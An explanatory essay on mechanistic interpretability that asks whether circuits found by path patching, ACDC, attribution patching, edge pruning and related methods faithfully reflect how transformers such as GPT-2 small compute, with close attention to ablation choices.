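# Whether reduced circuit models of transformers faithfully capture full-model computation

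## What a transformer computes and what a circuit claims about it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs, in enough detail to write the procedure down. Most of them study transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer is too large to explain whole, so they usually pick one narrow behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and search for a small part of the network, called a circuit, that is enough to produce it. If the circuit still gives the full network's answers when the rest is disabled, they tend to take it as a description of how the network does the task. Researchers disagree about whether this inference is justified, both for circuits and for other reduced models, meaning smaller or simpler stand-ins for the full network. Examples include pruned networks and copies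 in which simpler trained layers replace some of the original ones.

Researchers can read every weight and intermediate value in the network and rerun it as often as they like, but they don't know what algorithm it implements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this difficulty using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. For a neural network, the implementation is the matrix multiplications, which researchers can already inspect.

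### Inside the transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. A token whose logit is *g* higher than another's is therefore $e^g$ times as likely.

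The network first looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector that exists separately at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each later part of the network reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. At any depth, the stream is therefore its initial value plus everything that earlier parts have added, and a contribution stays in it unless a later part adds the negative.

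GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which a good deal of the circuit literature rests, has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. Each layer contains twelve attention heads $h_1, \dots, h_{12}$, which run in parallel, followed by one multi-layer perceptron or MLP, written $m$. With normalisation left aside, a layer updates the stream $x$ in two steps:

$$x' = x + \sum_{j} h_j(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + m(x')$$

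Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot products of the query with each key, passed through softmax, give weights that sum to one. The head also computes a value vector at each position, takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that these operations separate cleanly, with queries and keys determining which positions the head draws on and the value and output matrices determining what it copies from them. Each head in a layer adds its contribution independently of the others.

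An MLP processes each position separately. It projects the stream into a larger set of neurons, typically four times the stream's dimension, applies a non-linear function that suppresses weak activations, and projects the result back down. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a position where attention has already gathered the signals for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge". An MLP can combine these into a signal for the landmark, then add associated facts stored in its weights, such as the city where the bridge stands. They say MLPs hold more than two thirds of a language model's parameters. MLPs have also been harder to explain than attention. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they analysed, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them. The MLP in layer 0 is called MLP0.

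The network applies layer normalisation before each attention stage, before each MLP and once at the end. This subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned linear map. Beckmann and Queloz compare it to setting an audio signal to a standard level. The divisor depends on the entire stream, so removing one large contribution changes the scale of all the others in the input to later parts of the network. After the last normalisation, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at each position into logits.

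### From forward pass to graph

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to logits. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can redraw the pass as a graph. Its nodes are the components they can choose to keep or remove, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. For example, a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small reads the sum of 66 contributions: the embedding, the outputs of the 60 heads in layers 0 to 4, and the outputs of five MLPs. Each contribution can affect the head's query, keys or values, and researchers usually count these as separate inputs, so the head has 198 incoming edges. For the whole model, Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the logits) and roughly 32,000 edges.

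This graph is only one way to divide up the network. Researchers have also used graphs whose nodes are whole layers, single neurons, or learned features, which are directions in a layer's activations that track some property of the text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that even with the components fixed, the same forward pass can be drawn as several mathematically equivalent graphs, which allow interventions of different precision. Changing a node's output alters what every later component receives, while changing a single edge alters only what one component receives from another. A still finer graph represents every path from input to output separately, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so experiments on it are often impractical.

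A circuit is a subgraph of such a graph, together with the claim that this subgraph carries out a given task. Everything else in the model is the circuit's complement. It would be natural to imagine lifting the circuit out and running it alone, but its components take as input a sum to which the complement also contributes, and something has to fill those places. So researchers run the full network and overwrite the complement's activations with values that carry no information about the current input, an operation known as ablation. (The replacement may be zeros, an average, or activations from a different prompt.) In the notation of Miller and colleagues, the circuit's output $F$ on an input $x$ is

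$$F(x) = M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = \tilde a)), \quad a \notin C$$

where $M$ is the model, $C$ the circuit, $a$ an activation outside the circuit and $\tilde a$ its replacement. The "do", borrowed from the theory of causal inference, means that the experimenter sets the value by force. What people call the circuit's answer is therefore always the answer of the full model under an intervention.

### The indirect object task

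The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Each sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of them as the giver, so the correct continuation is the name that has appeared only once. A person could do the task in three steps: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

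Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which is positive whenever the model rates "Mary" above "John". Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Even so, the mean probability of the right name was 49%. The logit difference doesn't depend on how much probability goes to other words, so it separates the choice between Mary and John from the question of whether a name should come next at all. It also suits the architecture because, apart from the final normalisation, each component's output adds directly to it.

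Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads and made two claims about it. The first is that these heads can do most of the task when the other heads are ablated. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that certain heads detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

### Same answer, different steps

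Selection sort and insertion sort both turn the list 3, 2, 4, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, but they take different steps. Selection sort first finds the smallest item and swaps it into first place, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. Insertion sort works from the left and slots each item into place among those before it, so its first move gives 2, 3, 4, 1. The two procedures produce the same output for every list, so comparing final outputs can't show which one a machine is running, but inspecting its memory after the first move on this list can.

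Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting to explain the worry that a reduced model may reproduce a neural network's outputs by different steps. A reduced model has output faithfulness to the degree that its outputs on a task match the full model's, and mechanistic faithfulness to the degree that it reaches them by the same intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. In their definition, an explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations over a stated distribution of inputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) keeps that definition and adds that matching an explanation to a mechanism first requires decomposing the model into meaningful components. What counts as an intermediate step therefore depends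 partly on how the researcher decomposes the model.

Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 8 plus 7 is 3. Earlier work had found one algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock, in such a network. Other networks use a different algorithm, the Pizza, or something more complicated, and some run several copies of an algorithm in parallel.

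The difference matters in practice because interpretability researchers test circuits on narrow sets of prompts. The two sorting procedures agree on every input, but two mechanisms inside a network may agree on fifteen sentence templates and differ on a sixteenth. Olah points out that a reduced model whose mechanism differs from the original's may generalise differently to inputs unlike those used to build it. That risk is acceptable to someone who only wants a low-compute way to predict the model's answers on IOI sentences, but not to someone who wants to know what the model will do with an unfamiliar sentence.

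### The inference from matching outputs to mechanism

A circuit experiment yields an observation about an altered network, namely that its outputs stay close to the original's when the complement is ablated. The conclusion researchers want is about the unaltered network. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

1. The ablation removed what it was meant to remove and nothing else.
2. The circuit's outputs match the full model's on individual inputs, not only on average.
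3. Nothing outside the circuit does the same job.
4. The retained components do in the circuit what they do in the full model.
5. No rival circuit fits equally well.

Conclusion: the model computes the behaviour this way.

The premise about ablation is needed because ablation can remove too little information or do more than remove it. If the replacement values still carry information about the current input, part of the complement still contributes to the output, and the circuit gets credit for it. If the replacement values also disturb the model, for example by pushing the residual stream to a scale that later components never receive in normal use, the score reflects that disturbance as well as the missing parts.

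Researchers usually report a circuit's performance as a mean over many prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 3 and 4, and the circuit's are 6 and 1. Both means are 3.5, but the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. The essay *how far can observation take us* uses "observational faithfulness" for the strict standard, under which the circuit and model must give the same output on every input in a stated domain.

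Wang and colleagues offer a thought experiment for the third premise. A model contains two identical circuits that run in parallel, and it answers correctly if either of them does. A researcher who finds one circuit can ablate the other and see no loss in performance. The circuit passes this test, but it is only half of the explanation, true but partial, because the model uses both. Wang and colleagues call the missing property completeness, which means that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task.

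The fourth premise is that activations inside the circuit correspond to those in the full model. A failure of this premise would be more serious, because the circuit might then not describe even a part of what normally happens. The retained components keep their weights and compute by the same rules, but some of their inputs now come from the ablation instead of from the complement. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this change context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. A head that copies "Mary" in the full model might copy it in the circuit for another reason, or might contribute something in the circuit that it never contributes in the full model.

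In the thought experiment, the model runs both duplicate circuits, and a full explanation lists both. Rival circuits are competing descriptions of the model. They are two subgraphs of about the same size, which may share many components or few, and both pass the same test, but at most one can be right about which components perform the computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an equivalence class of circuits, whose members differ in structure but can replace one another in function. If a search could have returned any member of such a class, the score alone gives no reason to prefer one member's account of how the model works over another's.

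## How researchers build reduced models

Whether a circuit has plausible rivals depends partly on how researchers found it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that many circuit studies follow. The researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that elicit it, chooses a number to measure it and decides which parts of the model count as components. The researcher then starts removing components, usually by patching, a form of ablation that overwrites activations on a normal ("clean") prompt with values saved from a "corrupted" prompt that differs in a key detail. Methods differ mostly in this last stage, but the earlier choices also limit the result. Any part of the model not included among the components stays active throughout, so the search can't be used to tell whether the task needs it.

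### Path patching by hand

Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit by starting at the logits and working backwards. At each stage they looked for heads that directly affect the parts they had already found. For this they introduced path patching, which measures what one head, the sender, contributes to a chosen receiver without counting any influence that passes through other heads. Their corrupted prompts have three unrelated names in place of the original ones, so the grammar stays the same but no name repeats. The procedure is as follows:

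1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one, and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with every head held at its clean value, except the sender, which gets its corrupted value. MLPs and layer normalisation recompute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver would compute in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, force the receiver to the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

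A large drop in the last run means the path matters. Since the MLPs recompute in the second step, an effect that travels from sender to receiver through an MLP counts as direct.

Patching three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, sharply lowered the logit difference when the logits were the receiver. The first number is the layer and the second is the head. At the final token, these name mover heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention weight on the right name. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through a head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. The name was there more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test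 relies on the output of this MLP, MLP0, which is not part of the circuit. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

The next stage was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into their queries pointed to heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the repeated name. They attend from the last token to the second "John" and write something that steers the name movers away from the first "John". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in what they write, one carrying the identity of the repeated name and the other its position. They did this by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences in which one signal was scrambled or reversed. The resulting logit differences fit a simple sum well:

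$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. $s_{\text{tok}}$ takes the same values for the name signal, or 0 for a random name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the weight of the name signal. Reversing both signals changed the measured logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

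The S-inhibition heads get their information from the second "John", so the last step was to find the heads that put it there. Two are duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, which attend from the second "John" to the first. Two more are induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9. An induction head normally continues a repeated sequence: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, it raises the score of B when A comes up again. It finds B with the help of previous-token heads (here 2.2 and 4.11), which label each token with the one before it. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads seem instead to pass on the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate how this works.

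The circuit also includes three less sharply defined heads of the duplicate-token and induction types, and eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are ablated. This brings the total to 26, or 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues also report that the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. This percentage is much lower because the circuit keeps each head only at the position where it performs its function.

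Wang and colleagues followed the largest effects and had no formula for when to stop. They describe their choice of backup heads, those with an effect above 2%, as arbitrary. They did not intervene on MLPs, layer normalisation or embeddings when building the circuit, so they actually tested 26 heads plus all twelve MLPs. Working by hand helped because each stage included experiments on what the heads do, such as the copying test. An automated search returns a list of components or edges, whose functions researchers still have to work out.

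### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the removal stage with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the full graph $G$ and visits the nodes from output to input. At each node it tries removing every incoming edge in turn, which means giving the node that edge's value from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the predictions of the reduced graph with the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. If $H$ is the current graph and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

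$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the researcher's choice. A higher one gives a smaller circuit that strays further from the model.

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges for this task, all of which earlier manual work had identified. Results elsewhere depended heavily on the settings. On two small transformers with a known algorithm, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but did poorly when it used corrupted prompts. On one task, even the order in which it visited the incoming edges affected the outcome. The choice of metric also matters. When an early version used the IOI logit difference instead of KL, the shrinking graph's logit difference ranged between 1.5 and 5.0 within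 a single run, while the full model's is about 3.55.

ACDC is also slow because it needs a new forward pass for each edge, and its running time grows with the number of edges and the number of prompts. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC took more than five hours on 200 IOI prompts using one high-end GPU.

### Estimating every edge at once

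Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of each removal from a gradient. The gradient of the metric $L$ with respect to an edge's activation $e$ gives the change in $L$ for a tiny change in $e$. If $L$ were a straight line in $e$, multiplying this slope by the whole distance from the clean value to the corrupted one would give the exact effect of patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use this first-order approximation:

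$$L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(e = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose an edge carries the values (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to those values is (0.5, −0.3). The estimated effect of patching the edge is (0 − 2) × 0.5 + (2 − 1) × (−0.3) = −1.3. EAP computes this score for every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, averages each edge's scores over prompts, and keeps the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP took 21 seconds on the 200 prompts that took ACDC five hours.

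EAP's estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching in a small model that predicts argument names in Python documentation. The correlation was weak ($R^2$ = 0.27), and EAP overestimated effects by a factor of about two. EAP still matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did on average over three tasks, which Syed and colleagues call surprising. The benchmark may partly explain this result. Syed and colleagues note that human-found circuits are imperfect, so matching them is only limited evidence of either method's accuracy.

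A more basic problem arises when the metric is flat at the clean activation. For example, suppose an activation $z$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric equals $z$ up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the slope at $z$ = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP also gives every edge a score of zero if the metric is the KL divergence from the full model, because this divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched.

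Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with integrated gradients, and call the combination EAP-IG. They take several blends of the corrupted and the clean prompt's embeddings, compute the gradient at each one, and use the average:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

$z$ and $z'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sending component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $z_v$ is the receiving component's input. Hanna and colleagues use $m$ = 5. If the activation in the example moves in proportion to the blend, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is still short of the true value of −1, but the edge no longer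 looks irrelevant, and more steps would bring the score closer.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits matched the full model's performance at least as well as EAP circuits did, even though both kinds shared many components with circuits found by real patching. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap with a reference circuit cannot replace testing a circuit's outputs. EAP-IG's advantage may not hold in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

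Because gradient scores take little compute, researchers also use them to choose which edges a slower method will consider. Khadka keeps the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores and lets a learned program prune only those, so any edge left out at this stage can't be recovered. On one family of tasks, the 3,000 edges together scored only 0.85 to 0.92 before any pruning, on a scale where the full model scores 1. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines EAP with learned masks and faces the same risk when setting its cut-off. It gives the S-inhibition heads as an example of components that have low scores but may work together with others. These heads affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend, so scoring each edge on its own can understate their role.

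### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC decides about one edge at a time and EAP scores each edge as if all the others were intact. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, adjusts all edges together. Each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ gets a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, called a mask, which mixes its clean value $y_j$ with its corrupted value $\tilde y_j$. The input to component $i$ is then

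$$\sum_{j} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j \big)$$

Gradient descent changes only the masks, not the model's weights. It lowers the KL divergence from the full model while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, the researcher rounds every mask to 0 or 1. Because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, the model has to store every output separately instead of keeping a single running sum in the residual stream, which takes a lot of memory.

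Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates and, unlike earlier work, tested on prompts that the search had not used. With about 97% of edges removed, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. By this measure, the ACDC circuit did worse than picking one of the two names at random, which would give about 0.69. Edge Pruning also recovered the correct circuits in two small transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into network weights. This is good evidence that the method can find a true mechanism, although compiled networks have much less redundancy than trained ones.

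The same method scales to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small. On a task of evaluating logical expressions such as "(not False) and False", a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues found this circuit using prompts with written instructions. A second circuit, found using prompts with worked examples, had 1,464 edges, 653 of which were also in the first. They infer that the model relies on much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. They also say that circuits with hundreds of edges remain hard to interpret, and their manual analysis covers only a small region of one circuit.

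None of these circuits is a smaller network that can run by itself. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) set out to build one in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. They report that simply deleting everything outside a known circuit gives "disastrous results". Their method instead works back from the last layer, removing each whole head, and optionally each whole MLP, if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold. The version based on averages replaces each removed component with a constant vector. The extracted models have up to 83% fewer parameters, but they are coarser than edge-level circuits because the method keeps or removes each component with all its connections.

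### Training the model to be sparse

Another way to get small circuits is to train a model with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, so each neuron can read from or write to only a few entries of the residual stream. This makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

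Even in a sparse model, where most weights are zero, researchers need a further search to isolate the circuit for a task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. The nodes of their circuits are individual neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the edges are the non-zero weights between them. Each node has an on/off mask, and a node that is off is held at its average activation over the training data at every token position. Training adjusts the masks to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes, and the circuit is the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15. At equal loss, circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability.

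The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP combines the token embeddings into two signals, one that marks any opening quote and one whose sign shows which kind of quote it is. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the final token attends to the opening quote and copies its type. This circuit includes the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues left active but did not count as part of their circuit.

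Gao and colleagues checked another circuit with more than output scores. This circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If the unpruned model works the same way, a long enough list should dilute the average and cause a mistake, and they found that it did. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake. Because the prediction concerned inputs outside the original task, its success is better evidence about the mechanism than a low loss on that task.

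Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of leading models. A sparse model's circuit also explains only that model unless the model is linked to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues have made a first attempt at such a link, so that a change to a signal in the sparse model carries over to an existing ordinary model.

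### Circuits of single neurons

Until recently, most researchers believed that neurons in ordinary models were too entangled to yield small circuits, which was one reason for training sparse models or sparse replacement layers such as transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge that belief with experiments on an ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the model on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents".

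Arora and colleagues attribute the earlier pessimism partly to which part of the MLP people studied. Previous comparisons used the MLP's output, after it has projected its neurons back down to the size of the residual stream. Their circuits instead use the neuron activations before that projection. The MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so individual neurons are natural units, whereas each entry of the output mixes contributions from many neurons. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

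The second change was to the scoring. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that treats the non-linear parts of the network as fixed multipliers at their values on the current prompt and needs only one backward pass. With these scores, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough to preserve the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and ablating that circuit removed the preference almost entirely. These results matched those of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express activations as learned features. On prompts that require finding the capital of the state a city is in, the researchers also found small groups of neurons that represent the intermediate step, and changing them changed the answer.

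The count of 200 leaves out attention. The nodes in the agreement experiments are MLP neurons at particular token positions, so the attention heads keep running, just as the MLPs do for the IOI circuit. Neither count includes everything the model needs for its task.

| Method | What the search favours | Unit it keeps or cuts | What it never removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching for IOI | Large drops in logit difference, judged by the researcher | Head at a token position | MLPs, normalisation, embeddings |
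| ACDC | Few edges, each removal adding little KL divergence | Edge, usually at all positions together | Normalisation |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Large estimated effect on the metric | Edge, at all positions together | Normalisation |
| Edge Pruning | Low KL divergence and a target share of removed edges | Edge, at all positions together | Normalisation |
| Pruning of weight-sparse models | Low task loss and few nodes | Neuron, attention channel, or residual read or write, at all positions together | Single weights between kept nodes |
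| Neuron circuits with RelP | Large estimated effect on the logit difference | MLP neuron at a token position | Attention heads, normalisation |

### Why a high-scoring circuit can be the wrong one

Khadka's program learns by trial and error which edges to cut, and its reward makes explicit a goal that most of these methods share. The program gains whenever a cut raises

$$w \times (\text{share of candidate edges cut}) \;-\; \lambda \times (\text{shortfall})$$

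Here $w$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights. The shortfall is how far the match between the circuit's predictions and the model's falls below a required level $\tau$, and it is zero once the match reaches $\tau$. Because $\lambda$ is large, falling below $\tau$ greatly reduces the reward. Once the match reaches $\tau$, only cutting more edges increases the reward. The formula does not include activations inside the circuit, so two subgraphs of equal size that both reach $\tau$ get the same reward, even if only one uses the same intermediate steps as the model.

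A preference for small circuits can lead a search method to discard part of the true mechanism. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads feed an MLP that outputs 1 if either head does, and gave it a prompt on which both heads are active. ACDC tests one head first and removes it, because the output stays the same while the other head is active. Removing the second head would then change the output, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit gets a perfect score but contains only one of the two heads, and the order of testing determines which one. A gradient-based method missed both heads in the same test.

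Searching for the circuit that performs best on the task, instead of the one that best matches the full model, also biases the result. Without its two negative name movers, the IOI circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, higher than the full model's 3.56. A search that maximises the logit difference will therefore drop these heads even though the model uses them. Conmy and colleagues saw this happen on IOI. When they used KL divergence as the metric, they recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds.

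A flexible enough search can also produce a circuit that the model does not contain. To test for this, Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained model's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then used each method to search for a subgraph that reproduces the original model's predictions. All the methods did better on the intact model, so they were detecting something real. But with zero ablation, two of them also made progress on the scrambled model. One of the two, Subnetwork Probing, had some success there with corrupted activations too. It learns a mask for each component, much as Edge Pruning does for each edge. Edge Pruning came later and was not part of this test, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computation.

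Khadka argues that further checks can rule out such artefacts. Ablating the discovered circuits destroyed the behaviour, random subgraphs of the same size failed, and the circuits contained most of the heads that earlier studies had identified. The first check is useful because a circuit that was only half of a redundant pair would fail it. The other two are easier to pass. The earlier studies relied largely on patching with similar metrics, so they may share the same errors. A random subgraph is a weak baseline for a circuit optimised by search, and a second optimised circuit built from different edges would be a much stronger one.

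## What is put in place of the removed parts

Inferring a model's mechanism from a circuit's outputs requires assuming that ablation removes the right information and disturbs nothing else. Whether this is true depends on the replacement values, and the same circuit can look excellent with one kind of value and useless with another.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Write $a(x)$ for a component's activation on the prompt $x$. Four rules for replacing it are:

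| Rule | Replacement for $a(x)$ | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything the component writes | Nothing |
| Mean | The average of $a(x')$ over a set of reference prompts $x'$ | Differences between prompts | Whatever is the same on all reference prompts |
| Resample | $a(x')$ for one reference prompt $x'$ | The link to the current prompt | Whatever is the same on all reference prompts, plus details of $x'$ |
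| Optimal | The constant that brings the ablated model's outputs closest to the full model's | Differences between prompts | Whatever a single value can contribute to the task |

Suppose a component outputs $h = 3.5$ on half of all prompts and $h = 2.5$ on the other half. A later neuron computes ReLU$(h - 2)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron normally outputs 1.5 or 0.5. Zero ablation sets $h$ to 0, so the neuron outputs ReLU$(-2) = 0$ on every prompt, which it never normally does. Mean ablation sets $h$ to 3, so the neuron always outputs 1. Resampling takes $h$ from a random prompt, so the neuron outputs 1.5 or 0.5, but half the time this is the wrong value for the current prompt.

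The component carries information here about the kind of prompt, along with a constant level of at least 2.5 that keeps the neuron active. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation and resampling remove only the information about the prompt. The neuron's average squared error is 0.25 with mean ablation, 0.5 with resampling and 1.25 with zero ablation. More generally, the average squared distance from the true activation is twice as large for a random draw as for the mean.

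Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed choosing the constant by gradient descent instead. They note that the mean is the best constant if error is squared distance and everything downstream is linear. The mean is therefore the best constant in the example, where the neuron's response is a straight line between 2.5 and 3.5. If the component's two values were 3.5 and 0.5, the neuron would normally output 1.5 or 0. Replacing the component with its mean, 2, would make the neuron always output 0. A constant of 2.75 would make it output 0.75 and halve the squared error.

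In resampling, the other prompt can be a random one from the reference set or, as in ACDC, a corrupted prompt matched to the current one. Li and Janson call the matched form counterfactual ablation and class it as only a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the current prompt. For example, a matched IOI prompt uses the same sentence template, so a component outside the circuit can still pass on information about the template.

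Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of information the model needed, and only the increase in loss from deletion measures how much the component matters. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which either makes the model process the prompt as a different one or conflicts with the information in the remaining components. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to distinguish two possible inputs. If that component's information were removed, a sensible model would give each label a probability of one half, and the loss would rise modestly. If the component instead carried its value from the other input, the model would give the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss would be infinite.

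### What the reference prompts have in common

Mean ablation and resampling both need a set of reference prompts. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used the ABC distribution, a set of corrupted prompts with three names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". They averaged each head's output over these prompts, separately for each token position.

The averages don't contain information about which name is the duplicate, but they do contain what all the prompts share, namely that two people appear, someone gives something away, and the next word should be a person. If a head outside the circuit helps the model predict that a name comes next, its average output still does so after ablation. The IOI circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small produces Mary rather than John once it is going to produce a name, but not how it comes to produce a name at all. The logit difference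 doesn't measure this either, because it only compares the two names.

The test depends on the reference set. If the replacements were resampled from ordinary IOI prompts, each would carry signals about a repeated name in some other sentence, and some of those signals would favour the wrong answer. ABC prompts avoid this because they have no right answer to insert. Gao and colleagues instead averaged over their models' whole training set. Little is constant across that text, so their circuits have to account for more of the behaviour.

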